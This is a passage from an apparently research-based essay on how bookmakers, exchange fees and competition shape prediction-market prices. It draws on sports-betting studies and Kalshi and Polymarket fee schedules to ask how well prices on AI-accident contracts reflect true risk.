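Without a margin, the simulated bookmaker ends up with an estimate of the crowd's belief that it could publish beside its price. The conflict in this case is between profit and disclosure. With a margin, the bookmaker also lacks some of the information, because people whose beliefs fall in the no-bet interval place no bets. It can then infer the average belief of those who buy Yes and of those who buy No, but not the average belief of the whole crowd.

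If the price includes no margin, a reader who knew the operator's belief, *g*, could also recover the crowd's belief by squaring the price's odds and dividing by the operator's odds. In the accident example, (1/21)² divided by 1/49 is 1/9, the odds of a 10% chance. The method requires an accurate value of *g*. A reader who took *g* to be 1% would infer a crowd belief of 18%, and one who took it to be 4% would infer 5%. The operator has a commercial reason to keep its estimate private, since customers who trusted a figure of 2% would stop paying 4.5 cents for Yes. If there is a margin, even knowing *g* isn't enough, because the price of Yes depends on how beliefs are distributed among its buyers.

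Recovering the crowd belief matters less if the operator knows more than the crowd. If the true risk is 2%, the price of 4.5% is off by 2.5 points and the crowd's belief of 10% is off by 8. The price is closer to the truth than the crowd belief is whenever the true probability is below 7.3%, halfway between the price and the crowd belief. This can be true even when the operator's estimate is worse than the crowd's. If the true risk is 7%, the operator is off by 5 points, the crowd by 3 and the price by about 2.5. The bookmaker sets the price for profit, but the price is the geometric mean of the operator's and the crowd's odds. This gives the two opinions equal weight, which is sensible if they are equally good, so the reader may benefit.

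Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that sports bookmakers judge probabilities at least as well as their best customers. A bookmaker taking bets on AI accidents has no comparable record to learn from. It can still lose money by misjudging a probability. At a price of 4.5 cents, its expected profit of 3.2% becomes an expected loss if the true probability is above 4.5%. Over thousands of football matches, such losses would weed out bad forecasters, but they may never do so over a handful of questions about unprecedented events.

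An operator unsure of its own estimate has reason to protect itself with a wider gap between its prices. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, calculate how much wider in a model where the crowd's average belief is correct and individual beliefs extend a distance L on either side of it. A bookmaker who knows the true probability sets one price L/3 above it and the other L/3 below. A bookmaker whose estimate is typically off by L/3 sets its prices twice as far from that estimate and expects half the profit. With beliefs extending 21 percentage points each way, the gap would grow from 14 points to 28.

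The bookmaker in the theorem also never revises its own belief in light of the bets, which it uses only to work out what customers believe. If it adopted the crowd's belief, its best price without a margin would equal that belief and its expected profit would be zero. Intermediate cases exist, such as the monopolist simulated by Das and Magdon-Ismail, which accepted early losses to learn from trades. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (2010) builds on the same line of work and suggests that such a market maker might provide liquidity without substantial loss.

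The claim that profit and information are "fundamentally incompatible" is therefore too strong in general. The theorem applies to an operator that disagrees with its customers, is confident enough to bet against them, and faces no competition.

### Rival bookmakers

Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets*, model a market in which competition pushes every bookmaker's profit down to a normal rate. Each price then equals the bookmakers' own probability multiplied by a common factor that covers costs and profit, so rescaling the prices recovers that probability exactly. Customers' beliefs don't affect the price, because any bookmaker that tried to exploit those beliefs would lose its customers to a cheaper rival.

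So competition moves the price from a compromise between the operator's belief and the crowd's to the operator's belief alone. In the accident example, the price would fall from 4.5 to 2 cents, further from the crowd's belief. Whether this gives the reader a better estimate of the risk depends on whether the operator or the crowd is more accurate.

With only a few bookmakers, the price lies somewhere in between. Whelan (2026), in *Monopoly and Oligopoly*, models firms that compete over how many bets to take but don't undercut one another. Bettors stake equal amounts on any bet that looks profitable to them. Suppose the bookmakers know that the risk is 2% and have no costs, while customers' beliefs range evenly from 2% to 18%, for an average of 10%. The model then gives these prices for Yes:

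| Number of bookmakers | Price of Yes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 cents |
| 2 | 4.8 cents |
| 5 | 3.6 cents |
| 10 | 3.0 cents |

Ten competing bookmakers still charge 50% more than they think the contract is worth. A monopolist's margin would give readers little warning of its markup on Yes. Customers put the probability of No at 98% at most, so No costs 98 cents, and the two prices add up to just $1.04. But the entire 4-cent excess is in the price of Yes, and rescaling the prices to total $1 lowers the implied probability of Yes only from 6.0% to 5.8%. Whelan finds a similar problem in matches between unequal teams, where the margin is smaller than in close matches although the bookmaker's rate of profit is higher. Hegarty and Whelan (2026), in *Market structure and prices in online betting markets*, report that odds on over 150,000 football matches, from two markets with different levels of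 competition, fit this account.

Competition doesn't always remove the gap between buying and selling prices. *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (Onger and Foscari, 2026) models two or more market makers who post prices to a trader who knows more than they do. If one side of the market were profitable, a rival would offer a slightly better price and take all the business, so expected profit on each side is zero. A spread remains because the trader buys when the contract is worth more than the midpoint of the two prices and sells when it is worth less. If the market makers know only that the probability is between 0 and 20%, with every value equally likely, they buy at 5 cents and sell at 15. The spread grows in proportion to their uncertainty, so a wide spread on an AI contract doesn't prove that anyone is overcharging.

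Competing market makers also need not pass on what informed people know. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026) argue in *Who Aggregates Information?* that market makers on an order book keep their offers outside the range into which news could move the price, and that this drives informed traders to an LMSR market if one is available.

### Other kinds of bettor

Few people work out Kelly stakes before they bet, so it matters whether the result depends on Kelly betting. For the monopolist whose customers' beliefs are spread evenly between 2% and 18%, the profit-maximising price of Yes is 4.9 cents if the customers are Kelly bettors and 6.0 cents if they all stake the same amount, as in Whelan's model. Both prices lie between the operator's belief of 2% and the crowd's average belief of 10%.

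The reasons differ, though. When stakes are equal, the monopolist's price is the geometric mean of its own probability and the highest belief in the crowd, here the square root of 2% × 18%, or 6%. The crowd's average belief doesn't affect the price. As Whelan observes, the bookmaker would charge the same if all the customers whose beliefs were below the true probability disappeared. Even a reader who knows the operator's probability therefore can't infer the crowd's average belief from the price.

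Aldous and Bruss assume that bettors buy contracts in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price, and they restrict the model to probabilities that aren't close to 0 or 1. The midpoint between the monopolist's profit-maximising buying and selling prices is then two-thirds of the true probability plus one-third of the crowd's average belief. If the bookmaker knows that an event has a 40% chance, and bettors' beliefs are spread evenly from 34% to 76%, it buys Yes contracts at 38 cents and sells them at 52. The midpoint is 45%, and the crowd's average belief of 55% is above both prices. As in the Kelly model, profit rises with the crowd's error and with disagreement among bettors.

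Another assumption is that bettors learn nothing from the price. Many gamblers stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that this is equivalent to moving one's belief towards the price and then staking the full Kelly amount. A person who believes 10%, sees a price of 4.5% and stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount acts like someone who believes 5.9%. If everyone does this, the bookmaker sells a quarter as many contracts at every price, so its best price stays at 4.5 cents and its expected profit falls to 0.8% of bettors' wealth. The gap between price and belief then depends on which belief is used. The price is 5.5 points below what people believed before they saw it and 1.4 points below what they believe afterwards.

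If bettors differ in confidence, the crowd belief in the formula becomes an average weighted by both wealth and confidence. In the extreme case, the no-trade theorems apply and nobody bets, so the monopolist's profit depends on customers who don't consider why it is willing to sell to them.

Over many bets, such customers should also lose influence as they lose money. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market without a bookmaker in which 100 Kelly bettors bet repeatedly on the same kind of event. After the event had occurred in 10 of 15 rounds, wealth was concentrated among bettors who put its probability at roughly two-thirds. Each bettor's belief stayed fixed, but the wealth-weighted average belief moved as a rational person's would after seeing the same results.

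This mechanism rewards a particular kind of accuracy. Gu and colleagues give an example in which a forecast is closer to the truth than the market by the usual squared-error measure, yet a Kelly bettor using it has an expected loss of 28% of their wealth. The forecast gave only 4% to an outcome with a true probability of 80%, and such errors lead to heavy losses under Kelly betting. The mechanism also needs repeated bets. AI laboratories release models often enough for bettors to build up a record, but a contract on the first AI catastrophe has no earlier rounds in which better-informed bettors could have grown rich.

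Zhu and colleagues also assume that bettors' beliefs are drawn independently from the same distribution and are unrelated to their wealth. If rich people are more worried than poor ones, the formula without a margin still works as long as the crowd belief is the wealth-weighted average. Sudden news is a bigger problem for the method of learning from bets. If 10,000 bettors have averaged 10% and the next 1,000 average 30% after an announcement, the running average reaches only 11.8%. A competent bookmaker would restart the average after the announcement, so this is a weakness of the algorithm more than of the theorem.

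The assumption most likely to fail in AI markets is that no bettor already knows the answer. A Kelly bettor who is certain of the outcome stakes everything. In the accident example, suppose that some of the money belongs to insiders who know whether the event will happen, while everyone else's beliefs still average 10%. The bookmaker can raise its price to limit its losses, but without a margin no price is profitable once insiders hold more than about 7% of the money. Whelan likewise finds that, when the other bettors have realistic beliefs, the market collapses once the insiders' share rises above a low level. A bookmaker that wants to offer bets on a laboratory's next release therefore has a strong reason to identify the laboratory's employees and turn them away.

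## How real bookmakers treat informed bettors

Sports bookmakers have always had some customers who know more than they do. Economists have obtained betting records from a few bookmakers, which show how far these firms move their prices to exploit ordinary bettors and how they protect themselves from informed ones.

### Levitt's football contest

Levitt (2004), in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*, tested the popular belief that a bookmaker tries to attract equal money to both sides of a bet. A bookmaker that achieves this can pay the winners with the losers' money and keep its commission whatever the result.

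Levitt studied American football, where people usually bet against a handicap, or point spread. If the home team's handicap is 3 points, a bet on the home team wins only if the team wins by more than 3. A bettor on either side typically risks $110 to win $100, which is equivalent to paying 52.4 cents for a $1 contract, so the margin is 4.8%. The bookmaker adjusts the handicap instead of the price. A handicap that is too large has the same effect as an overpriced contract on the favourite.

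Bookmakers publish their odds but rarely the amounts people bet, so Levitt used data from a contest that an online bookmaker ran in the 2001–02 season. In it, 285 people each paid $250 to pick five games a week against the handicap for 17 weeks. They made 19,770 picks on 242 games. *How Do Markets Function?* (2002), an earlier version of Levitt's study, describes the contest in detail.

In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks were on one side. Only 20% of games had a split of 55 to 45 or closer, compared with the nearly two-thirds expected if contestants had picked at random. The imbalance was also predictable. Favourites attracted 60.6% of picks, and away favourites attracted 68.2%. A bookmaker that wanted to balance its book could have raised the handicap on away favourites.

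Favourites were also poor bets, beating the handicap in 48.2% of 4,793 games over 21 seasons. Levitt concluded that bookmakers predict games better than their customers do, know which teams customers like, and make the terms on those teams slightly worse than fair.

In Levitt's model, *f* is the share of the money on the favourite, *p* is the probability that a bet on the favourite wins, and *v* is the commission on losing bets, here 10%. The bookmaker's expected gross profit per dollar bet is

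(2 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − 1

The bookmaker's expected profit is 5% of the amount bet if the money is balanced or if each side has an even chance of beating the handicap. If 63% of the money is on a favourite with a 48% chance of beating it, the expected profit rises to 6.1%. On a single game with that split, the bookmaker loses 22% of the amount bet if the favourite beats the handicap and gains 32% if it doesn't. These swings largely cancel over a season of about 250 games, and Levitt estimated that such a bookmaker would lose money in fewer than one season in 100.

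The model also gives the most profitable handicap. If the favourite's share of the money falls linearly as the terms get worse, the most profitable *p* is exactly halfway between 50% and the value that would balance the money. Near even odds, this nearly matches the compromise between the operator's and the crowd's beliefs that Zhu and colleagues derived.

Levitt calculated that customers would win 49.45% of their bets on average, which would raise gross profit from 5% to 6.16% of the amount bet, a gain of 23%. The calculation assumes contestants had no skill in choosing which favourites and which underdogs to back, but they won 50.1% of their picks. A bookmaker taking those bets would have made 4.8%, slightly less than with a balanced book. The contestants may just have been lucky, but the contest is much better evidence that the book was unbalanced than that the imbalance increased profit.

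Informed bettors limit how far a bookmaker can distort its prices. At these prices, a bettor who wins more than 52.4% of the time makes a profit, so if favourites won less than 47.6% of the time, anyone could make money by backing every underdog. Favourites actually won 48.2% of the time, so the average distortion was less than two percentage points from an even chance. That was close to the limit, and away favourites, at 46.7%, were slightly past it.

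### Unbalanced books, uncertain gains

The contest differed from ordinary betting because entrants paid a single fee and risked no money on individual picks. In *Does Sportsbook.com Set Pointspreads to Maximize Profits?*, Paul and Weinbach used the shares of actual dollars bet on each team at a large online bookmaker in the 2006–07 season. They estimated that a typical home favourite with a 7-point handicap attracted over 61% of the money, and an away favourite with the same handicap attracted over 77%. In the 103 games where at least 70% of the money was on the favourite, the underdog beat the handicap 64% of the time.

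That season seems to have been unusually good for bookmakers. Humphreys (2010), in *Prices, Point Spreads and Profits*, examined average betting shares at four online bookmakers, including Sportsbook.com, over four seasons. In more than nine games out of ten on average, the bets were too uneven to guarantee the bookmaker a profit. Humphreys simulated the returns from these positions at the final handicaps, assuming equal total bets on every game:

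| Season | Simulated return | Return with a balanced book |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3.7% | 5% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 5% |
| 2007 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 2008 | 5.5% | 5% |

The average return is about 5.5%, roughly a tenth more than a balanced book would earn. But the return varied by about 37 percentage points from game to game, so even over 995 games luck could easily move the average by more than a percentage point. In *The sensitivity of findings of expected bookmaker profitability*, Krieger, Fodor and Stevenson (2013) repeated Levitt's analysis with data from a similar contest in 2004–2010 and found a "dramatically smaller" gain. They also suggested that favourites were no longer such poor bets.

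The evidence that bookmakers accept unbalanced books is much stronger. *Illegal Sports Bookmakers* (Strumpf, 2003) used records that Brooklyn prosecutors had seized from illegal operations. One large bookmaker often won or lost $100,000 in a day on bets of about $500,000, as Whelan recounts in *The Balanced Book Myth*. Legal bookmakers take similar risks. *The Book Balancing Myth* (Whelan, 2026) shows that the weekly profit margins of the three largest in New York State fluctuate widely, and that one of them, BetMGM, lost money in a week of October 2024.

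A bookmaker can take much more money on one side of a bet without distorting its price. Flepp and colleagues, whose work Whelan reviews, obtained a German bookmaker's data on bets on whether football matches would have more than 2.5 goals. About 80% of the money was on more goals, but bets on either side had the same average return. This bookmaker apparently posted its own estimate plus a margin and let its customers bet as they liked. Whelan also doubts that exploiting the demand for popular teams is an important source of profit today, because DraftKings, the second-largest US sports bookmaker, now publishes how its customers' money is divided, which it probably wouldn't do if that information helped people beat it.

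For someone reading the odds, this weakens the first premise of the argument about AI markets. Real bookmakers do take positions against their customers, as the theorem assumes, but this shifts prices only slightly in football betting, the market economists have studied most closely. The shift is small partly because football has long records from which to estimate the fair price and many people ready to bet against a bad one.

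### Limits, refusals and personal prices

Levitt's account requires that better-informed bettors supply only a small part of the money bet. Bookmakers can ensure this by choosing their customers. Paul and Weinbach point out that a bookmaker may refuse any bet from any person and may limit bet sizes. They suggest this is one reason predictable errors in the odds can persist.

Bookmakers serving the general public tend to base each customer's maximum stake on their betting history, according to Whelan's *Agreeing to Disagree* (2026). Strumpf found that the larger illegal bookmakers also used betting history to set prices. They routinely gave worse odds to New Yorkers who always bet on the Yankees, the city's baseball team. Levitt cites Strumpf's argument that much of a bookmaker's internal organisation exists to protect it from talented bettors.

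Outsiders can't easily tell how many people a bookmaker restricts. Its website shows the odds but not the limits, so a reader can't know whether a successful forecaster could bet $10,000 at the displayed price or only $10. Betfair, by contrast, shows how much money is available at each price.

A bookmaker's incentive to restrict bettors grows quickly with how much they know. Someone who risks the usual $110 to win $100 and wins 55% of the time gains an average of $5.50 per bet. By Levitt's estimate, the bookmaker expects to make about $6.16 on an ordinary customer's bet of the same size, so the profit from roughly one ordinary bet covers the loss on each skilled one. An insider who already knows the result gains $100, which takes about 16 ordinary bets to cover.

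Levitt observes that bets on horses and dogs, where owners and trainers have inside information, usually go into a pool. The operator takes a fixed cut and the winners share the rest, so the operator earns the same amount however well informed the winners are. Some people also have inside information about the events that AI contracts cover, which may be one reason to expect exchanges rather than bookmakers to offer them.

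A bookmaker can restrict a customer and still use what they know. It could let a successful customer bet only $10, then change its price for everyone else in response to the bet. But someone who can win only a few dollars has little reason to do much research or to reveal what they find. The information may then never reach the price, which is loss in the sense used here.

### Bookmakers that accept large informed bets

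*Returns on complex bets* describes another group of bookmakers, specialist online firms that earn a small margin on each bet, make up for it with high volume and attract professional gamblers. Pinnacle is a well-known example. Much of their business is in Asian handicaps, which give one football team a notional lead. The lead often includes a fraction of a goal, so that a draw is impossible.

A low margin narrows the no-bet interval, so more people's opinions can affect the price. A bookmaker that knows a customer has been right in the past can treat that customer's bet as evidence and correct its price before the next customer arrives.

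Comparing odds on the same matches is the best way to judge which approach produces better forecasts. Hegarty and Whelan found that ordinary bets on a home win, an away win or a draw had a strong *favourite-longshot bias*, meaning that bets on unlikely outcomes lost more per dollar than bets on likely ones. Asian handicap bets on the same matches had no such bias. Hegarty and Whelan attribute the difference to customers' sensitivity to price. If Manchester City has an 80% chance of beating Burnley, an optimist who puts it at 90% will overpay by at most an eighth. An equally optimistic Burnley supporter, who puts Burnley's chance at 30% instead of 20%, will overpay by up to half.

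This doesn't prove that accepting informed bets improves a bookmaker's prices. Whelan, in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, finds the same difference even when the same bookmakers quote both kinds of odds. The comparison is therefore between markets with different degrees of competition, not between firms that accept winning bettors and firms that exclude them.

Betting exchanges provide further evidence, since they have no reason to exclude winners. Whelan cites a comparison covering 799 horse races, in which bookmakers' odds showed the bias but Betfair's average odds didn't. Another comparison, covering 5,478 football matches, found that Betfair's odds predicted results more accurately than bookmakers' odds. One study of 1,004 English Premier League matches found a slight bias on Betfair, but Whelan found none in a sample of more than 200,000 matches.

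So markets open to informed bettors have the better record in sport, although the studies don't separate the effects of information and competition. The difference would also be larger if restrictive bookmakers couldn't copy other bookmakers' prices. Strumpf found that illegal bookmakers' prices closely followed those in the legal market, and Levitt notes that bookmakers offer nearly identical handicaps on a given game. A bookmaker that turns good forecasters away can still publish an accurate price by copying one that those forecasters helped to set elsewhere. If no operator accepted large informed bets on an AI question, bookmakers would have no such price to copy.

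### Paying to learn

A bookmaker can gain a lot from knowing the true probability. In the earlier example, the true probability is 40% and customers' beliefs lie between 34% and 76%. Under Aldous and Bruss's formulas, a bookmaker that knows the true probability expects to earn about two and a half times as much as one that centres its prices on the customers' average belief.

Informed customers' bets can reveal what they know. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures* explains that a market maker's prices both earn money and produce information by giving people a chance to trade. If the spread is too wide, few people trade and the market maker learns little. This is why the monopolist that Das and Magdon-Ismail simulated could profit overall by narrowing its spread, even though it lost money at first.

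A two-period example shows how this works. Suppose an event has a probability of either 10% or 30%, and a monopoly bookmaker considers the two equally likely. Each customer's estimate is equally likely to be five percentage points too high or five too low. Each customer will buy or sell one contract at any price no worse than their estimate. One customer arrives in the first period, and the bookmaker can then change its prices once before the others arrive.

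If the bookmaker cares only about the first customer, its best choice is to buy at 5 cents and sell at 35. When the true probability is 30%, a customer who thinks it is 35% buys, and the bookmaker gains an average of 5 cents. When the true probability is 10%, a customer who thinks it is 5% sells, and the bookmaker again gains an average of 5 cents. Customers who think it is 15% or 25% don't trade, so half the time the bookmaker learns nothing. Its expected profit is 2.5 cents.

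Now suppose the bookmaker lowers its selling price to 25 cents. If the probability is 30%, every customer buys and the bookmaker loses 5 cents on each. If the probability is 10%, nobody buys, and half of customers still sell at 5 cents. The bookmaker expects to lose 1.25 cents on the first customer, but it always learns the probability, because that customer buys only if it is 30%. It can then set its prices 5 cents either side of that figure and earn 5 cents from every later customer. Without that knowledge, it would earn an average of 2.5 cents from each.

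| First selling price | Expected profit on first customer | Chance of learning the probability | Expected total with 2 later customers | Expected total with 20 later customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 cents | 2.5 cents | 50% | 10 cents | 77.5 cents |
| 25 cents | −1.25 cents | 100% | 8.75 cents | 98.75 cents |

The bookmaker profits from the lower price if more than three customers follow. The lower price also helps outside readers, because the midpoint of the later prices is always the true probability.

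A bookmaker profits from taking informed bets only if it keeps the benefit of what it learns from them. If a rival can copy the corrected price and undercut it, the first bookmaker has paid for information that earns the rival money. A bookmaker with many related contracts gains more, because one informed bet can improve several of its prices.

Quick settlement matters because the bookmaker learns from settled bets which customers to take seriously. In the example, it knows that every customer's estimate is nearly right. In practice, it would need about 400 settled bets at even odds from a customer before a 55% success rate was two standard deviations above chance. Levitt found no sign that contestants who did well early in the season continued to do well, but each contestant made at most 85 picks. Over 85 picks, someone with a true success rate of 55% would average only about four more correct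 picks than someone who guessed, a difference within the normal range of luck.

A market maker can also become overconfident in its estimate. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures* reports that earlier learning algorithms settled quickly on the right price but adjusted very slowly if the true value later changed. The paper's own algorithm widens its spread when recent trades no longer fit its estimate. In experiments with human traders, it had more stable prices and lower expected losses than an LMSR market maker. However, its possible loss has no fixed limit.

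### Would it pay on an AI contract?

Contracts on which laboratory will have the top model on a given date meet most of these conditions. They recur, settle quickly and attract millions of dollars, and knowing about one month's models helps an operator price the next month's contracts. An operator could afford to lose money to a good forecaster in March if what it learned improved its prices in April. Insiders would still be a problem, because their information may be useful only once.

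A bookmaker has much less opportunity to recover the cost on a one-off contract about a distant event. Suppose the first customer in the two-period example will bet only if the expected winnings cover $1,000 of research. The bookmaker must then be prepared to lose $1,000 on average to learn the probability. Knowing it is worth 2.5 cents for each contract that later customers want to trade, so the bookmaker needs 40,000 such contracts to break even, for which customers would stake about $22,000. By comparison, Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 contracts averaged about $8,000.

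Paying an expert is even harder to justify for contracts on a catastrophe. If the possible probabilities were 1% and 3%, and customers' errors were half a percentage point, the expert's knowledge would be worth a quarter of a cent per contract. The bookmaker would need 400,000 contracts, with about $200,000 in stakes, to recover the expert's fee. It could spread the cost over contracts on different dates or kinds of accident, but it would still wait years to discover whether the expert was any good.

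An operator could instead hire the expert, as sports bookmakers hire people to set their odds. Levitt suggests that this works in sport because a few specialists can predict games better than bettors as a whole. In financial markets, such specialists may be impossible to find because of inside information and the difficulty of valuing companies. Forecasting AI accidents also involves inside information and hard estimates, and there are few past cases on which to test a candidate.

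Without an expert or enough future trade, the bookmaker in the original example does best to keep its prices at 5 and 35 cents. If the first customer doesn't trade, their midpoint stays at 20%, whether the true risk is 10% or 30%.

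## Trading fees and their effect on prices

The fees that Kalshi and Polymarket charge could distort the prices on their exchanges, even though the companies don't set those prices. A fee may discourage buyers of Yes more than buyers of No, so that the two sides balance at a different price. It may also keep some people from trading at all.

### Fees in a market that would otherwise be accurate

*How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) models a market whose price would equal the true probability without trading fees. Some traders overestimate that probability and others underestimate it, but they are right on average. They follow the same cautious betting rule that makes a price equal the crowd's belief.

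Suppose the exchange charges each side a flat 1 cent per contract. When Yes costs 10 cents, its buyers pay 11 cents in total and buyers of No pay 91 cents. Anyone who puts the probability between 9% and 11% expects to lose on either contract, so the people with the most accurate beliefs don't trade. The fee affects the remaining buyers of Yes slightly more than those of No. For the same expected profit per contract, a cautious trader now buys 16% fewer Yes contracts than No contracts, so the price must fall a little below the true probability to balance the two sides. Whelan's calculations show that equal fees leave the price exactly at the true probability only when that probability is 50%, a condition that one abstract of the paper omits.

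Kalshi charges a fee of $0.07 × *p* × (1 − *p*) per contract, where *p* is the price in dollars. Betfair and similar exchanges instead take a commission on winnings, which also lowers the price of an unlikely outcome. At a price of 2 cents, a 7% commission makes Yes worth buying only for someone who puts the probability above 2.15%, and No only for someone who puts it below 1.86%. The commission raises the first threshold slightly more than it lowers the second, so it deters a few more buyers of Yes than of No.

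Whelan also considers charging twice Kalshi's fee, but only to winners. This fee takes a much smaller share of a longshot's winnings than of a favourite's, which encourages people to buy Yes on longshots and pushes the price above the true probability.

If the true probability is 2% and traders' beliefs are spread evenly from almost zero to about 4%, Whelan's equations give these results:

| Fee | Price of Yes | Average loss for Yes buyers | Average loss for No buyers |
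|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 cents | 0% | 0% |
| 1 cent per contract, both sides | 1.69 cents | 26% | 1.3% |
| Kalshi's formula, both sides | 1.94 cents | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| 7% of winnings | 1.96 cents | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Twice Kalshi's formula, winners only | 2.07 cents | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Only the flat fee moves the price by more than a tenth of a cent. It also excludes about half of the traders, compared with 7% under Kalshi's formula. Whelan's prices stay close to the true probability because the optimists and pessimists who still trade are equally wrong. If the optimists were more mistaken than the pessimists, the traders with moderate opinions could not offset them, because the fee would have excluded them.

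With every kind of fee, buyers of Yes lose a larger share of their money than buyers of No. The average charge per contract is about the same on both sides, but it is a much larger share of a 2-cent stake than of a 98-cent one. This difference is a favourite-longshot bias in returns. *On Prices and Returns in Commercial Prediction Markets* (2023), the published version of Whelan's paper, points out that the bias can arise even when traders are right on average. Heavy losses on longshots after fees therefore don't prove that longshots are overpriced.

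### PredictIt's 10% charge

The fee on PredictIt, a US market that operated as a research project, did allow large distortions. PredictIt took 10% of the gain on each profitable trade and charged nothing on losing trades. In 2016, the economist Rajiv Sethi noted that its prices for which party would win the presidential election added up to $1.08. Buying No on all three listed outcomes cost $1.96 and was certain to pay $2.00, because exactly two of the three No contracts would win.

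PredictIt required traders to deposit only their worst possible loss, so without fees they could have collected the 4 cents without committing any money. The fee could turn that profit into a loss because PredictIt calculated it on each contract separately. If neither major party had won, the trader would have gained a total of 99 cents on two contracts and lost 95 cents on the third. The fee on the 99 cents would have been about 10 cents, leaving a loss of about 6 cents.

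On Intrade, an earlier market, computer programs removed such price discrepancies almost immediately. During the previous presidential campaign, the most active account there traded nearly four million contracts and made a profit of $62,000, typically by selling contracts on several candidates at the same time.

The distortion on PredictIt could be largest when one outcome was very unlikely. Sethi gives the example of a question with two answers priced at 99 and 10 cents. Buying No on both costs 91 cents and pays $1, but if the less likely answer wins, the fee of 9.9 cents exceeds the 9-cent gain. By the same arithmetic, a contract on a 2% risk could have stayed at 11 cents, with its opposite at 98, without offering a riskless profit. Even rescaled to add up to $1, the prices would have implied a risk of 10%.

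The fee didn't prevent all correction, though. Someone who believed the risk was 2% could have bought No for 89 cents and expected to gain about 8 cents after the fee. That trader would have risked losing 89 cents, while the programs on Intrade took almost no risk. Sethi proposed charging the fee on a trader's net profit from all the contracts on a question. In the election example, the fee would then have been 0.4 cents, leaving a riskless profit of 3.6 cents for anyone who helped correct the prices.

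### What Kalshi and Polymarket charge

Under the fee schedule Kalshi filed with its regulator, the fee for an order of C contracts is $0.07 × C × *p* × (1 − *p*), rounded up to the next cent, with no further charge when the contract resolves. In a comparison last checked in September 2026, InGame (2026), a gambling trade publication, found that takers still paid this rate and makers paid a quarter of it.

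For a contract priced at 50 cents, the fee is 1.75 cents, or 3.5% of each side's stake. At 2 cents, the fee is 0.137 cents, which is 6.9% of the Yes buyer's 2-cent stake but only 0.14% of the No buyer's 98-cent stake. Apart from rounding, the Yes buyer's fee is 7% × (1 − *p*) of the stake, so it never exceeds 7%. Kalshi earns about 13 times as much from a contract traded at 50 cents as from one traded at 2 cents.

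Polymarket uses the same formula with other multipliers. Only takers pay fees, and makers receive rebates. The current multiplier is 0.05 for technology and elections, 0.01 for economics and most other politics, and zero for geopolitics. The technology multiplier was 0.04 before a revision dated November 20, 2026. The fee for betting on an AI accident therefore depends on how the company classifies the contract. At a price of 2 cents, a taker buying Yes pays a fee of 4.9% of the stake if the contract counts as technology and nothing if it counts as geopolitics.

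Kalshi also exempts some contracts from fees. According to the sports site Saturday Down South, these include "Will the Citrini Scenario Materialize?", which was inspired by a research firm's account of an economic crisis caused by AI.

Rounding can sharply raise the cost of a small order. The fee on a single Yes contract at 2 cents is 1 cent, half the stake. The fee on ten contracts is 2 cents, or 10% of the stake, and the fee on a hundred is 14 cents, or 7%. According to Oddpool, a website about prediction markets, Kalshi refunds a user's excess rounding charges each month if they total more than $10. Since rounding adds less than a cent to each order, a trader would need more than 1,000 orders in a month to qualify.

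Many people reach Kalshi through a broker that charges a flat fee. InGame reports that customers of Robinhood, a popular trading app, pay 2 cents per contract at any price, half to Kalshi and half to Robinhood. Sleeper's *Fee Disclosure* (2025) sets out the same terms at another broker. A customer who buys Yes at 2 cents therefore pays 4 cents in total and loses money on average unless the event has at least a 4% chance. A customer who buys No at 98 cents pays a full dollar and can't profit, even if certain that the event won't happen.

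So brokers' customers can push a very low price up but have no reason to push it down. That leaves people who trade directly on the exchange, and pay its lower fees, to bring the price down when it is too high. Kalshi itself once charged makers a flat quarter of a cent, which InGame noted was a quarter of the stake on a 1-cent contract, but it later replaced this charge with the formula.

### How often cheap contracts pay

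*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) compares Kalshi's prices with outcomes from 2021 to April 2025. The sample covers 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events and excludes contracts with less than $1,000 of trading. For each contract, the paper uses the last price before trading closed and, where available, the last price in each of the ten preceding 24-hour periods. This gives 313,972 prices, counting Yes and No separately.

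The higher the price, the more often the event happened, and prices became more accurate as closing approached. But purchases at 10 cents or less lost, after fees, more than 60% of the money staked, while purchases above 50 cents earned a small profit. This bias appeared in every category Bürgi and colleagues examined and at every level of trading volume, although it seemed weaker in 2025.

Two features of the data limit what the 60% figure can show about AI risks. Most of the contracts were open for only a day or two, and all the prices come from the last ten days of trading, whereas a contract on an AI catastrophe might run for years. Contracts also traded only in whole cents, so when an event had become almost impossible, a bet on it still cost at least 1 cent, which probably accounts for part of the loss.

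Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared subjects using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le estimated how much the odds implied by prices had to be stretched or compressed to match the frequency of outcomes:

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds implied by the price

If *a* is zero and *b* is 1, prices match outcomes. If *b* is greater than 1, prices are too close to 50%, which makes unlikely events look too likely. On Kalshi, *b* was 1.83 for political contracts between two days and a month before closing, so, ignoring *a*, an event priced at 70 cents happened about 83% of the time. Sports prices were nearly accurate in the last week before closing, but more than a month ahead *b* was 1.74. Political prices were also too close to 50% on Polymarket.

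The right correction for a cheap contract therefore depends heavily on its subject. More than a month before closing, *b* ranged from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sports. Again ignoring *a*, a price of 5 cents would correspond to a 5.6% chance for entertainment and 0.6% for sports. Le has no separate category for AI and leaves out prices below 5 cents, so the study can't provide a correction for a contract at 2 cents.

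Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied Polymarket with 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had held the contract until it resolved. For purchases below 10 cents, the answer depends on how they average the results:

| Method of averaging | Return on purchases below 10 cents | Frequency of winning minus price |
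|---|---|---|
| All purchases pooled | −19.3% | −0.23 percentage points |
| Each contract counts equally | −6.3% | +0.24 percentage points |
| Each event counts equally | +4.1% | +0.20 percentage points |

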